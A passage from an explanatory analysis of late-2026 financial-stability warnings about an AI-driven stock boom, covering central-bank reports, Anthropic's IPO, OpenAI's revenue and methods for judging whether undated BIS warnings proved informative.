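The September assessment came out during a sell-off in chip shares, but no general crash followed that month. *September-Crash ist ausgefallen* (2026) (roughly, "The September crash didn't happen"), a German market commentary from early October, added that many individual shares had corrected. The pattern was similar the previous winter, when the indices were less volatile than the shares in them.

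Borrowing became more expensive during the autumn. In its November *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB reported that the main central banks were raising interest rates to contain inflation and that long-term government bond yields had risen considerably. It said optimism about AI had supported markets "despite recent volatility" and was partly offsetting the damage from the energy shock, which would be worse if that optimism faded.

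The ECB thought markets could fall if news about AI adoption disappointed. It judged that euro area banks had little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets and were well placed to absorb shocks, but could still lose money through their links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders. This view of banks is more reassuring than one would expect from the ECB's talk of high valuations in September, which came from Boris Vujčić, who also signed the foreword.

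The US Federal Reserve gave its view in the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported on 19 November that the committee, like the ECB, had drawn attention to risks from AI. Some members had also suggested raising rates by half a percentage point in December, twice the usual step. The headline's "bubble" is stronger than the "potential correction" Vujčić wrote of in the foreword.

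On the day of that report, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares gained 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

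The sale shows that demand for AI shares was still strong two months after the BIS reported growing caution. It also eased concerns about leverage a little, because companies don't have to repay money raised by selling shares. Based on BIS figures, the $81 billion was at least half of what the five hyperscalers borrow in a year.

The share price is a less reliable guide to Anthropic's value. At $97 a share, a value of $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the company sold only about 5% of its shares. The most enthusiastic buyers can set the price of such a small portion, and it may fall when earlier investors and employees start selling. The price also rose at least 45% from its low within two weeks, which suggests that investors agreed little on the company's value.

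OpenAI's revenue is more direct evidence about income from AI. Fortune, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so OpenAI was taking in about $4.2 billion a month.

Two flat months matter because investors had expected very fast growth. A company that triples its revenue every year grows by about 9.6% a month, since $3^{1/12} \approx 1.096$. At that pace $50 billion would have become $60 billion in two months. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing". Two months is also too short to establish a trend, and customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google, in which case total AI revenue could still have been rising. That would do little to help the companies that had built data centres because of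 OpenAI's orders.

The share sale and the flat revenue are compatible, because a share price depends on the income that investors expect a company to earn years from now. Together they mean that AI share prices had come to depend more on that expected income.

### How to score a warning without a date

A forecast with a date and a probability is easy to score. Suppose the BIS had put the chance of a 20% fall in world share prices within a year at 30%. The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is

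$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the fall happens and 0 if it does not. A low score is better. The forecast would score 0.49 if prices fell and 0.09 if they did not, and the average over many forecasts would show whether the BIS did better than someone who always gave the historical frequency of such falls.

The BIS gave no probability $p$ and no deadline in its warnings, so nobody can calculate this score for them. The 15% rise in the S&P 500 after September 2025 does not disprove that prices were vulnerable, because vulnerable prices can go years without crashing.

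A later fall in share prices would not prove the BIS's reasoning. If the Federal Reserve raised rates by half a point and shares dropped by 20%, the BIS would look right even if technology companies' debts had played no part. In a smaller example, Jinrongjie linked the selling of technology shares on 14 September to the AI developers' call for a slowdown.

It is more useful to test the mechanism that each warning described.

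| Claim | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| High valuations expose shares to bad news | Expensive shares fall more than cheap ones after the same news | They fall no more than cheap ones |
| Rising leverage makes the boom fragile | Companies with more debt lose more in the next sell-off | Debt makes no difference to their losses |
| Disappointing returns could end the building boom | Lenders withdraw and orders fall after weak AI income | Lenders keep financing data centres through a long period of weak income |
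| A fall in share prices would now do more damage to the economy | Household spending falls by more than after earlier falls of the same size | Spending falls by the same amount or less |

Indebted companies may also be smaller or more dependent on a single customer, so an economist making these comparisons would have to allow for that before blaming the debt.

Most of the early evidence supports the BIS. The BIS found that in the winter of 2025–26, the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default rose most for those with weaker credit ratings. Listed funds that lend to companies also lost about 5 percentage points more if they had lent heavily to software firms. However, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta rose on 14 September 2026 despite those companies' heavy spending.

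The clearest evidence against the BIS would be a sharp fall in AI shares in which leverage did not matter. If the shares lost a third of their value but indebted companies did no worse than others, few borrowers defaulted and household spending held up, the BIS would have been wrong about vulnerability. A boom that ended quietly would also count against it if income from AI grew fast enough for companies to pay down their debts. But if banks and supervisors had acted on the warnings by limiting risky loans, a mild outcome might show that the warnings had worked.

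### Whether the BIS would eventually be right anyway

A critic could fairly say that an institution that warns every quarter is bound to be right eventually. If a correction began in 15% of quarters, whatever the BIS said, the chance of at least one would be 56% over five quarters ($1 - 0.85^5$) and 96% over five years. A correction in 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence of foresight. It also would not confirm five separate warnings, because all five concerned the same boom.

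A warning is informative only if it comes more often before falls than at other times. Suppose shares fall sharply in one year out of five, and the BIS warns before 90% of those falls but also in 60% of the other years. After a warning, the chance of a fall is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%$$

compared with 20% before it. If the BIS warned every year, the chance would stay at 20%, and the warning would carry no information about timing.

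The record since September 2025 gives the critic some support. The BIS warned when investors were cheerful, in September 2025 and June 2026, and also when they were wary, in December 2025 and in March and September 2026. A year is too short to show whether the BIS would stop warning if the danger receded. But its message did change with conditions. Its concern about debt grew as the companies borrowed more, and in March 2026 it reported that the Magnificent 7's price-earnings ratios had fallen.

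The BIS has warned in turn about valuations, investor sentiment, capital spending and leverage, so it can match almost any fall in stock prices to an earlier warning. It would be fairer to judge each warning only by the mechanism the BIS named at the time.

A warning that usually comes early can still be worth heeding if acting on it costs little enough. Suppose a supervisor can make banks hold more capital against loans to data centres, at a cost of $1 billion a year, and this would prevent $20 billion of losses in a bust. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of a bust is above 5% a year. An investor who sells all their shares pays far more for protection. Someone who sold out of the S&P 500 on 15 September 2025 could buy back at a lower price only if the index fell by more than 12.7% from its level a year later. A 10% correction would take it to 6,822, still above the level at which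 they sold.
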